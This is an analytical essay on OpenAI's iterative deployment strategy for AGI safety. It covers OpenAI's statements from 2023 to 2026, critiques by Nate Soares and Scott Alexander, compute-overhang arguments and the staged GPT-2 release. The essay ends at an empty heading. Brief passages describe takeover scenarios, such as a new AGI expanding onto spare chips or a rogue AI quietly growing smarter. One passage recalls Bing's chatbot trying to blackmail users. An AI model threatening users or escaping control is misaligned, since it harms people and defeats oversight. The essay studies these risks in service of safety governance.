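# Iterative deployment as OpenAI's approach to AGI safety

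## OpenAI's statements on AGI and what iterative deployment means

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using lessons from each release to make the next one safer. Since 2023, OpenAI has defended the practice as the safest way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described that year as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the claim most directly in *Reflections* (January 2025), writing that gradual release is "the best way to make an AI system safe" because it gives society time to adapt and lets the company learn from experience. Engineers usually show that a product, such as an aircraft, is safe before it is sold. OpenAI also tests its models before release, but holds that it can learn some of what it needs to know about them only once people use them.

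OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to scale up its research and deployment. *Our structure* describes the arrangement OpenAI announced on October 28, 2025, in which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation. This type of company must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors, and one of the Foundation's committees oversees safety and security. When the change took effect, the Foundation owned 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the rest. OpenAI, which judges whether its models are safe to release, therefore has shareholders who gain from their release.

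OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). With that many users, OpenAI can learn a great deal from a release, but any fault in it also reaches many people. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) warned of the harm from "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people".

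### What OpenAI means by AGI

OpenAI has never settled on one definition of AGI. Its Charter, which METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) dates to 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans". Two years later, in *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields.

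These definitions set different standards. The Charter's is about autonomy and paid work, so a brilliant assistant that needed constant direction would not meet it. The same assistant might well meet the 2025 definition, which required only human-level ability. The 2023 definition accompanies the argument for iterative deployment.

OpenAI uses the word "superintelligence" for AI beyond AGI. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI" and calls it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. A plainer term is "superhuman system", meaning one well beyond the best humans in most fields. OpenAI first argued for learning by release in the context of the path to AGI. But in *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the company was beginning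 to aim past AGI, at superintelligence, and the definition of iterative deployment does not guarantee that the approach works there too.

### How iterative deployment works, and what it is not

Iterative deployment is roughly a cycle in which OpenAI tests a new model and adds safeguards, releases it, watches how people use and abuse it, adjusts the safeguards and usage policies, and uses the findings to train and test the next model. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), an early use of the term by the company, explains why OpenAI learns from real use as well as from testing. However much a developer tests, there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

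OpenAI's ability to monitor how its models are used depends on how it distributes them. It offers the most capable ones through its own services and through an API, which lets other companies' programs use the model, so it can see misuse and act on it. Someone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can run and alter the model without the developer seeing, which removes the monitoring step from iterative deployment.

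The method is called iterative because of its last step, from one model to its successor. In its March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It cautioned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". Much of the dispute about iterative deployment concerns how far the lessons carry over, which is an empirical question.

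Three other practices are easy to confuse with it.

**Staged release** means releasing one model in steps, by model size or user group, with a check at each step. In April 2022 Altman announced a "research launch" of DALL·E 2, an image generator, so that a larger group of researchers and artists could help find ways to limit its downsides before a product launch, which he hoped would come that summer. OpenAI often treats staged release as part of iterative deployment, and in April 2023 it described releasing systems to a steadily broadening group of people. But a staged release checks whether a particular model is fit for a wider group, and it ends once everyone has that model.

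**Ordinary software updating** means shipping a product, hearing complaints and fixing it. Altman comes from the start-up world, where this is close to a core principle. "It's usually ok to be wrong if you iterate quickly", he wrote in a list of general advice on his blog in December 2023. In October 2025 he promised on the same blog that Sora, OpenAI's video app, would change at a very high rate and that missteps would be fixed quickly. With ordinary software, the fix goes into the same product and most mistakes do little harm. Iterative deployment applies this practice to a series of systems whose abilities keep growing, so a fix to one may not hold in the next, and a late mistake may do far more harm than an early one.

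**Internal deployment** means using a model inside the company that built it, while external deployment makes it available to customers or the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the two can differ even when the underlying model is the same. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request. An internal model may also read the company's private code, write experimental code and start training runs on the company's servers, which a public chatbot cannot do. External use leads to user reports, outside research and press coverage, but internal use gives the public no such information unless the company chooses to share it. A company can still learn from a model it uses only internally, but society gets little chance to adapt to that model.

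Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as *exclusively* internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that limit because a publicly available model may also be doing "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, and for most purposes its public availability makes no difference to the risk of those tasks. This seems right, so internal and external deployment are better thought of as two uses that one model can have at the same time. Some models go to staff first and to the public later, and others, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, may stay internal for their whole lifetime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) now distinguishes the two uses, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

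### Evaluation, misalignment and the two views of progress

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or behavior before anyone uses it. Testers might measure whether a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, or whether it deceives its operator. OpenAI said in April 2023 that, after training GPT-4, it spent more than six months making the model safer before releasing it publicly. Evaluation and iterative deployment complement each other in OpenAI's approach. Testing catches the harms that people thought to test for, and release is supposed to reveal the others.

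Misalignment occurs when a model acts against the intentions or instructions of the people responsible for it. In misuse, the model does what its user asks, and the fault lies with the user. OpenAI's March 2025 definition of misalignment is broader and includes behavior that conflicts with "relevant human values". Its examples include a model that influences people to do things they otherwise would not do and a model that undermines human control.

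OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. It covers biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It aims to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model rated High must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

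OpenAI writes in a footnote to the framework that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards before any such harm has happened. So even on the company's own account, there are dangers it should not wait to learn about from use.

OpenAI's choice of iterative deployment also rests on an expectation about how AGI will arrive. On the discontinuous view, AI jumps abruptly from solving toy problems to changing the world, and developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than their capabilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now explains its 2019 decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 in this way. On the continuous view, AGI arrives through many modest steps, and handling each system is practice for the next. OpenAI says it has moved from the discontinuous view to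 the continuous one, in which deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". That conclusion also depends on future failures resembling today's closely enough for developers to learn from them, and modest steps can still follow one another very fast.

### The statements

OpenAI and Altman set out the approach in eight texts. Altman wrote *Planning for AGI and beyond* and the three essays of 2025. He published the essays on his personal blog but uses "we" in them to speak for the company. Altman signed the May 2023 statement with two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The other texts, including *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), are credited only to OpenAI.

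| Date | Title | Author | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | OpenAI (Altman) | The case for deploying successively more powerful systems, and a call for public standards on when to stop |
| April 5, 2023 | *Our approach to AI safety* | OpenAI | The limits of laboratory testing as a reason to learn from use |
| May 22, 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | OpenAI (Altman, Brockman, Sutskever) | Special treatment for systems beyond AGI, including an international inspection authority |
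| January 2025 | *Reflections* | Altman | Gradual release as the best route to safety, and a turn toward superintelligence |
| February 9, 2025 | *Three Observations* | Altman | Early and frequent launches as a way for society and AI to "co-evolve" |
| March 2025 | *How we think about safety and alignment* | OpenAI | The continuous view, three purposes for deployment, and five safety principles |
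| June 10, 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Altman | An order of work: solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available |
| November 6, 2025 | *AI progress and recommendations* | OpenAI | Proposals for shared standards, public oversight and a wider "resilience ecosystem" |

### What deployment is for

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI said it deploys AI iteratively to learn about safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from the technology.

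Spreading benefits may be an excellent reason to release a model, but it is not a safety purpose. The same statement groups the ways AI can go wrong into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Learning from use is a response to misuse and misalignment, and giving society time to adapt is a response to disruption. Spreading benefits is not a response to any of the three. A release could spread benefits widely without the company learning anything or society becoming better prepared.

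OpenAI has two possible replies. The first is that its definition of safety, "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", includes the benefits. But the benefits are the purpose of the practice, and only the mitigation makes it safety. The second and better reply is that wide access to AI would decentralize power, as OpenAI argued in February 2023. Altman has since contrasted individual empowerment with the prospect of authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. If this is right, broad access does prevent one serious harm, but the argument is about who holds AI and doesn't help decide whether a particular model is safe to release. The distinction between benefits and safety matters in practice because benefits, like revenue, always count in favor of release, while a safety finding can count against it.

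### What to ask of a safety agenda

A company can believe sincerely in learning from experience without having a plan for doing so. To call the statements a safety agenda, a reader may fairly ask for answers to four questions:

- What will the company do, and before which decision?
- What does it expect to learn from a release, and what could it find that would change the next one?
- How will anyone tell whether the approach is succeeding?
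- Under what conditions will it delay a release, withdraw a model or stop training, and who decides?

Answering the questions requires rules for responding to whatever happens, not a forecast. OpenAI can reasonably object that planning in a vacuum is very difficult because, as it pointed out in 2023, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. But in the same statement, it also said that public standards on when to stop a training run or pull a model from use were important.

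When Altman launched the video app Sora 2 in September 2025, the announcement included a measure of success and a condition for shutting the app down. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives are better for having used it. If they don't, OpenAI will make significant changes, and if those fail, it will discontinue the service. Altman did not say who would do the measuring.

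In November 2025, OpenAI called it obvious that developers should not release a superintelligence until they have a dependable way to align it and keep it under control. This is also a condition, and a far weightier one, but OpenAI gave no test for when a developer has met it. The Preparedness Framework goes further by requiring the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. By September 2026, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI called that standard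 "aspirational".

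## The February 2023 statement, Planning for AGI and beyond

Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on February 24, 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out and less than three weeks before GPT-4 did. He thanked ten people for reading drafts, including two Microsoft executives, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, and Nate Soares, a researcher who thought OpenAI was on course to get everyone killed. In the text, Altman called the practice "continuous deployment" and "careful iteration", never "iterative deployment". Most of OpenAI's later arguments for it go back to the reasons he gave here.

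### The argument

OpenAI's argument starts from the premise that "what seems right in theory often plays out more strangely than expected in practice". A developer that worked in private until it had a safe AGI would be relying on theory throughout. Before AGI exists, only weaker systems can provide practical experience. OpenAI therefore planned to release those first and learn from them, so that it would face fewer situations in which it had "one shot to get it right".

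Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI is also better for society than a sudden one. People can see for themselves what AI does well and badly and work out what they want from it "while the stakes are relatively low", lawmakers can write rules, and the economy can adjust. He expected powerful AI to make the whole world change faster, so a society that first encountered it in finished form would have to absorb a great deal at once.

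The last part of the argument concerns takeoff, the period between the first AGI and far more capable systems. OpenAI considered a slower takeoff easier to make safe. In a footnote, Altman described four possible outcomes, with AGI arriving early or late and takeoff being slow or fast. He reported that many at OpenAI thought an early AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest. They reasoned that if AGI came early, developers might find it easier to coordinate, and a new AGI would have fewer spare chips to expand onto.

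"Gradual" can describe either OpenAI's releases or the takeoff itself. OpenAI can decide how often it releases models and how big each step is. Takeoff speed depends on how well AI can improve AI, how many chips exist and what other companies do, none of which a release schedule determines. Even a company that released a new model every month could find that one was an abrupt leap over the last. Altman made a fairly strong case for gradual release, but he offered little more than the footnote to support the further claim that OpenAI's way of working would help bring about a slow takeoff.

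Altman himself had doubts about the last part of the transition. He wrote that AI that could speed up its own development might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that OpenAI expected the transition to go fast near the end even if it began slowly. Experience from releases would then be hardest to use when it mattered most. He thought AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points. His plan therefore relies on learning from releases early in the transition and on some agreement between competitors later. OpenAI was still asking for such an agreement in September 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

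### Four conditions

Learning from weaker systems makes stronger ones safer only under certain conditions. OpenAI did not list them, but its argument needs all four.

1. Lessons carry over to the next system. What OpenAI learns from one model has to remain true of a more capable one. OpenAI expected to need new alignment techniques as its models grew more powerful, so it did not assume that every lesson would last.
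2. Failures show. Somebody has to notice when a model misbehaves or a safeguard stops working. OpenAI said it would need tests to tell when its current techniques were failing, which suggests that it did not expect ordinary use to reveal everything.
3. Failures are survivable. The harm has to be small enough for people to recover and try again. This is what "relatively low" stakes amount to, and critics of the approach argue that superhuman systems will break this condition.
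4. There is time to respond. The developer has to fix the fault, and society has to adjust, before a more capable system arrives. That depends on the pace of every leading developer as well as OpenAI's.

One example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4 and misbehaved in the same month that the statement appeared. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), recalled that the chatbot had tried to blackmail its users, and that everyone laughed it off because nobody came to harm. The failure was public and harmless, and Microsoft could change the chatbot at any time, so conditions 2, 3 and 4 held. Condition 1 is much less certain, because learning to stop a chatbot from making threats it cannot carry out may teach a developer little about a system that could carry them out.

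Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing to meet another. People may survive a fault that nobody notices, but they learn nothing from it, and a lesson that applies to the next system comes too late if that system has already been released. All four conditions were easier to meet for a chatbot in 2023 than they would be for an AI that does its own research.

### Reasons and promises

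Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to the statement has to separate its promises from its reasons and identify the conditions under which each promise would take effect.

| What OpenAI wrote | What would set it off | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A gradual transition is better than a sudden one | Nothing | Reason |
| More use of AI in the world will lead to good | Nothing | Reason |
| OpenAI will assist a safety-conscious rival instead of racing it | The rival comes close to AGI first | Promise with a trigger |
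| Developers should submit to independent audits | Each release of a new system | Trigger, but worded as an opinion |
| OpenAI will say more about audits | The end of 2023 | Promise with a deadline |
| OpenAI will change its plans for "continuous deployment" | A shift in the balance of upsides and downsides | Promise without a usable trigger |
| OpenAI is growing more cautious | Getting closer to AGI | Promise without a usable trigger |
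| Safety progress should rise relative to capability progress | Nothing | Aim without a trigger |
| OpenAI caps its shareholders' returns | Already in force | Existing arrangement |

The most definite promise came from OpenAI's Charter, which predates the statement. It committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander welcomed the clause but asked who would decide whether the chance was better than even, what counted as AGI, and which rivals were safety-conscious enough. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer plans so that it could not change the criteria later, and he set himself a reminder to check for progress on March 1, 2024.

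The clause is still in the Charter. But OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found that they don't mention stepping aside for anyone. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is stricter in one respect, because OpenAI might have to wait even if no rival were ahead of it. But Altman didn't say what would trigger such a period, and working with a rival temporarily is not a commitment to stop competing with it.

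OpenAI promised to change course if the downsides of release came to outweigh the upsides, but an outsider would find it very hard to show that this had happened. Altman named some downsides that could tip the balance, such as help to malicious actors, economic disruption and an unsafe race, but he gave no measure for any of them and did not say who would weigh them against the upsides. The pauses of 2026 later tested this promise.

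The ratio of safety progress to capability progress is also hard to measure, since neither has a unit. The computing power that a company gives its safety researchers is a rough proxy, and the early evidence on it is unfavorable to OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman systems, had trouble getting enough computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, said the same after resigning in May 2024.

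Altman argued that capping investors' returns improved safety because it gave them less to gain from the release of something catastrophically dangerous. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* explains that OpenAI dropped the cap in its October 2025 reorganization, and that all shareholders now own what OpenAI calls "traditional stock", which gains value as the company does. By Altman's 2023 reasoning, this removed a safeguard, though the nonprofit still controls the company.

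Audits have made more progress. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made third-party auditing one of a team's duties. Outside organizations have tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. But these organizations sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) confirms that the company reviews and approves what they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "auditing" only for checks of a developer's safety claims by independent experts with deep access to confidential information. It concluded that such auditing did not yet exist.

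In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI backed a measure to make independent audits compulsory (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In November it announced a pilot that places assessors from four outside organizations inside the company. One of the organizations is METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, the small testing project that Alexander had guessed was behind the 2023 audit passage. Altman had offered outsiders "employee level" access, and safety researchers complained to NPR that the pilot fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but credited OpenAI for choosing credible assessors when it was not required to have any.

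### Soares's comments on the draft

At the time, Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. He sent Altman comments on a draft and later published them next to the final wording, leaving out some passages at Altman's request.

In the draft, Altman wrote that deploying less powerful versions of the technology would help "avoid" a situation with one shot to get it right. Soares replied that releasing weak systems does not help with the one-shot problems he expected, and that the argument looked to him like a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of building more capable systems. The published version uses "minimize" instead of "avoid". This is more accurate, because there may still be cases in which the first attempt has to succeed, even after practice with weaker systems, but Altman did not add a plan for those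 cases.

Soares also objected to a passage on how safety and capabilities advance together. He thought capabilities were so far ahead that alignment researchers would need many years to catch up even if capabilities stopped improving. He expected humanity to die if the ratio of safety to capabilities stayed the same or improved only slightly. The published version of the passage adds the sentence about raising the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. OpenAI seems to have added this aim, which it has no way to measure, as a concession to Soares.

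Other edits were smaller. Soares found the promise to change plans too vague to understand. Altman added the words "around continuous deployment", which clarify which plans might change but not when. The draft listed OpenAI's own learning from its deployments as a benefit of a gradual transition. Soares pointed out that researchers can also learn by studying how models work inside, and the published sentence mentions only society's learning. Altman also cut a reference to OpenAI's plan for alignment research after Soares commented that the plan would basically fail unless the early systems were already very well aligned. The underlying idea of using AI to help find better alignment techniques stayed in another paragraph.

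Nine other people read drafts, so Soares may not have prompted every edit. He thought Altman had reworded the text to allow for more views, sometimes including Soares's, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind on the important disagreements. The edits support this view, since several make concessions in wording but none commits OpenAI to doing anything differently.

Soares's deepest disagreement was about takeoff. He expected sharp changes in what AI can do, whatever schedule OpenAI followed, and did not think continuous deployment would smooth them out. A sharp enough jump would break both conditions 1 and 4, because old lessons would no longer apply and nobody would have time to learn new ones. He also rejected wide access to early AGI, which he compared to giving every household a nuclear bomb. Altman left the passage on access unchanged. Soares applauded the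 sentence in which OpenAI undertook to act as if the risks were existential, but he doubted that the company would do so.

### What gradual release would look like

Alexander asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change, with a firm promise to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched at first, then wonder whether it was already a real threat. Alexander granted that OpenAI had a better excuse than an oil company. Every half-degree of warming does damage, whereas AI may be harmless until it reaches a certain level, so a developer could sensibly build chatbots now and become careful later.

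Alexander replied that even a harmless chatbot can leave alignment researchers less time to prepare for dangerous systems. If it becomes popular and draws money and talent into AI, those systems arrive sooner. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty, although Alexander suspected the forecasters were overreacting.

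Alexander then argued that, by OpenAI's own reasoning, a company that wanted to give society time to adjust would release one system, then wait until society had fully adapted to it and alignment researchers had learned everything they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not build everything in secret and release it all at once, and a company has many better options between that and full speed.

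Full adaptation is too strict a standard. Societies have arguably not finished adapting to the car, and a developer that waited for them to finish adapting to ChatGPT might never release another model. OpenAI could also cite its long wait before releasing GPT-4, but it spent those months making the model safer, not studying how people were adapting to ChatGPT.

A milder form of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that if OpenAI spaces out its releases to give society time, it should be able to say roughly how much time, or what sign of adaptation it is waiting for. The 2023 statement includes neither. Three years later, Altman wrote that society must "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this "requires time", again without saying how much. Condition 4 therefore depends on an amount of time that OpenAI has not tried to estimate in either text. OpenAI's November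 2025 recommendations address the separate question of whether society has in fact been adapting.

### The race, compute and fire-alarm arguments

The statement did not explain why OpenAI was moving so fast, so Alexander offered three explanations, which he pieced together from debates he had heard without asking the company. According to all three, moving fast early could leave more time at the end, when AI is dangerous and each month of study is worth more.

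In the race argument, the careful developers are, say, two years ahead of the careless ones. They can choose when to give up that lead by slowing down until the others catch up, but they can do it only once. If they slow down now, alignment researchers get two more years to study how to keep chatbots from using offensive language. If they wait until just before dangerous systems appear, researchers get those two years to work on something close to the real problem. In this argument, the leaders should therefore keep their lead for now by developing AI as fast as they can.

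The compute argument is that fast research now would make later progress slower and easier to notice. Developers can improve AI with better algorithms or more chips. If researchers work hard now, they will find most of the easy improvements in algorithms, and further progress will have to wait for chips. Chips are expensive and hard to buy in secret. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers cannot quickly find $1 billion for the next set, and others would notice if a terrorist group or a rogue AI tried to buy that many. If researchers hold back, the first AI somewhat smarter than people could find the easy improvements itself and become vastly smarter on the same hardware before anyone noticed. Alexander described this as a jump from an IQ of 200 to one of 1,000. The aim is to make the time between those two levels as long as possible, because an AI at the first level is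 dangerous enough to be worth studying and may still be friendly enough to help.

The fire alarm is a shocking but limited disaster, such as an AI killing a few people with a drone. Governments and companies would then take the danger seriously, and might agree to stop racing. It would be much better for the disaster to happen five years before superintelligence arrives than five months before, and faster progress now might lengthen the time between the two.

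Alexander was skeptical of all three. He observed that leads in the AI race had not lasted. DeepMind was the first big AI company, and OpenAI caught up with it. Within months of OpenAI's own advances, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models, and little-known start-ups had image generators to match DALL·E. This part of his answer has held up well. Desmarais reported that by April 2026 Anthropic was worth about as much as OpenAI. Valuation doesn't measure the quality of a company's models, but this gives little reason to think Anthropic had been left behind.

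Alexander also questioned how much more valuable the later time would be. Alignment researchers told him that they already had plenty to study in existing models and would prefer to understand those before the next generation came out. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. On Alexander's own figures, if faster progress had brought superintelligence forward by twelve years and the leader could later slow down for two, each of those two years would have to be worth six of the lost ones. The true ratio was surely lower, since the forecasters may have overreacted and OpenAI was not responsible for the whole shift, but the later years would still have to be much more valuable than the lost ones to justify the trade.

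Finally, the arguments depend on a lot going right later. Companies that have raced for years would have to start behaving responsibly at the critical moment and use their lead for safety instead of profitable products. Governments would have to respond well to a crisis, though they might ignore it or make it worse. If any of them fails, the time given up early is lost for no benefit. This may be the most damaging of Alexander's answers, because it applies even if the arguments are otherwise sound.

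Some evidence now supports OpenAI's argument about the fire alarm. When Lehane announced the company's support for four California bills in September 2026, he said that it had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Visible progress can evidently change which laws a developer supports. But Lehane also described the chance to pass such laws as a closing window, which is the situation iterative deployment was supposed to prevent.

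### Chips and the compute argument

The compute argument is the easiest to check against what OpenAI did next, because Altman had made a version of it in the footnote. Lovely explains the reasoning in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the cheaper and more plentiful computing power becomes, and a developer can use all of it to scale up the first AGI. AI researchers call this reserve a compute overhang. If AGI comes early, the reserve is small, and takeoff has to wait for factories to make more chips. Alexander's version is about algorithms and Altman's is about hardware, but in both a shortage of chips slows takeoff.

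In February 2024, a year after the statement, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely did not expect him to get it, but pointed out that even one percent of it would nearly double the previous year's worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment. If the plan worked, chip supply would limit AI progress less. *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reported Altman's reply to his critics, which was that people could work hard to secure the future or "write Substacks about why we are going [to] fail". This reply addressed people who thought the plan would fail, but Lovely was worried about what would happen if it succeeded.

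OpenAI has since bought large amounts of computing power. The website Aigazine put its planned infrastructure spending at over $1.4 trillion. In June 2026 the company unveiled Jalapeño, its first in-house chip, which Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) attributes to a long-term strategy of Altman's. Two months later, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), listed ten outside partners for chips, data centers and energy, and wrote that OpenAI was working on further generations of its own chip. She expected greater efficiency to increase total demand for computing, because cheaper AI makes more uses worthwhile.

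OpenAI could argue that an overhang consists of unused capacity, so if customers keep every new chip busy, none is idle for a new AGI to take over. This is partly right, but chips that are answering customers' questions can be reassigned. Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs finished models instead of training new ones, and a developer with a model that could do AI research would want such chips to run many copies of it. The part of the argument about visibility has held up better. Giant data centers are hard to hide, so governments can at least see who has the means to build the most powerful systems.

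Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about compute overhangs, it would be good to hear it from him. In *Our principles*, Altman explained why OpenAI was "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and why the world needed to drive the cost of AI infrastructure "way down". His reason was universal prosperity, which is a benefit of AI and not a safety measure. He also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the overhang.

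## The 2019 release of GPT-2 and OpenAI's 2025 account of it

In its March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explained one change of mind. It wrote that it had held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. Readers can check this claim against the reasons OpenAI published in 2019. The release is also a small test of condition 1, that lessons carry over to the next system, because OpenAI released four versions of the model, from smallest to largest, and did research between releases.

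### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could continue a prompt for a page or so in fluent English, though it sometimes wrote about things like fires burning under water. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

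GPT-2 came in four sizes, which OpenAI counted in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Larger versions wrote more coherent text.

| 2019 | Size released to everyone | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the three larger models and the training data |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger models with selected partners, and published samples of text from all four |
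| August | 774 million | Published a report on its findings and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting the model's text |

In May, OpenAI judged that many other groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, which it considered riskier than the smallest version but much less risky than the full model. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this plan. This stopping condition is loose but more definite than anything in the February 2023 statement.

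OpenAI had trained the full GPT-2 model before it released the smallest version. Lessons from each release could change whether and when OpenAI released the next version, but not how it built that version. The GPT-2 release therefore tested only part of the cycle that OpenAI now calls iterative deployment.

OpenAI also published the weights of each version, so it could not take one back. It kept control only over the larger versions it had not yet released, and only as long as nobody leaked them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI lost this kind of control over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company first offered it through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

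### What OpenAI and its partners found

Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2 for OpenAI. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the results and the terms of access. Partners had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, at Cornell University, tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. They gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, chose the most readable continuations, and showed them to readers. In one group, 72% found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. OpenAI said in August that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

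Kreps and McCain then ran a second study without hand-picking the text, which was closer to how a spammer would work. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72, and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the first raised the score by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI wrote in November that the small second gain made it more inclined to release the full model. Readers who noticed inaccuracies often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

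Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The copies produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of it but very rarely flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred would be good reason to suspect an account.

OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums, including ones with a history of spreading disinformation. Its staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly with little idea of how to do it, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. By November, staff had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. For condition 2,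 that failures show, this means OpenAI could detect misuse by amateurs but probably not by the people best able to do harm.

The partners' results on credibility and propaganda came from research that OpenAI arranged, much of it on models it had not yet released. OpenAI learned from publicly releasing the smaller versions that they had a range of good uses, such as correcting grammar and completing code, and it saw no misuse. The GPT-2 case therefore supports testing a model before release at least as strongly as it supports learning from its release.

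### The objections of 2019

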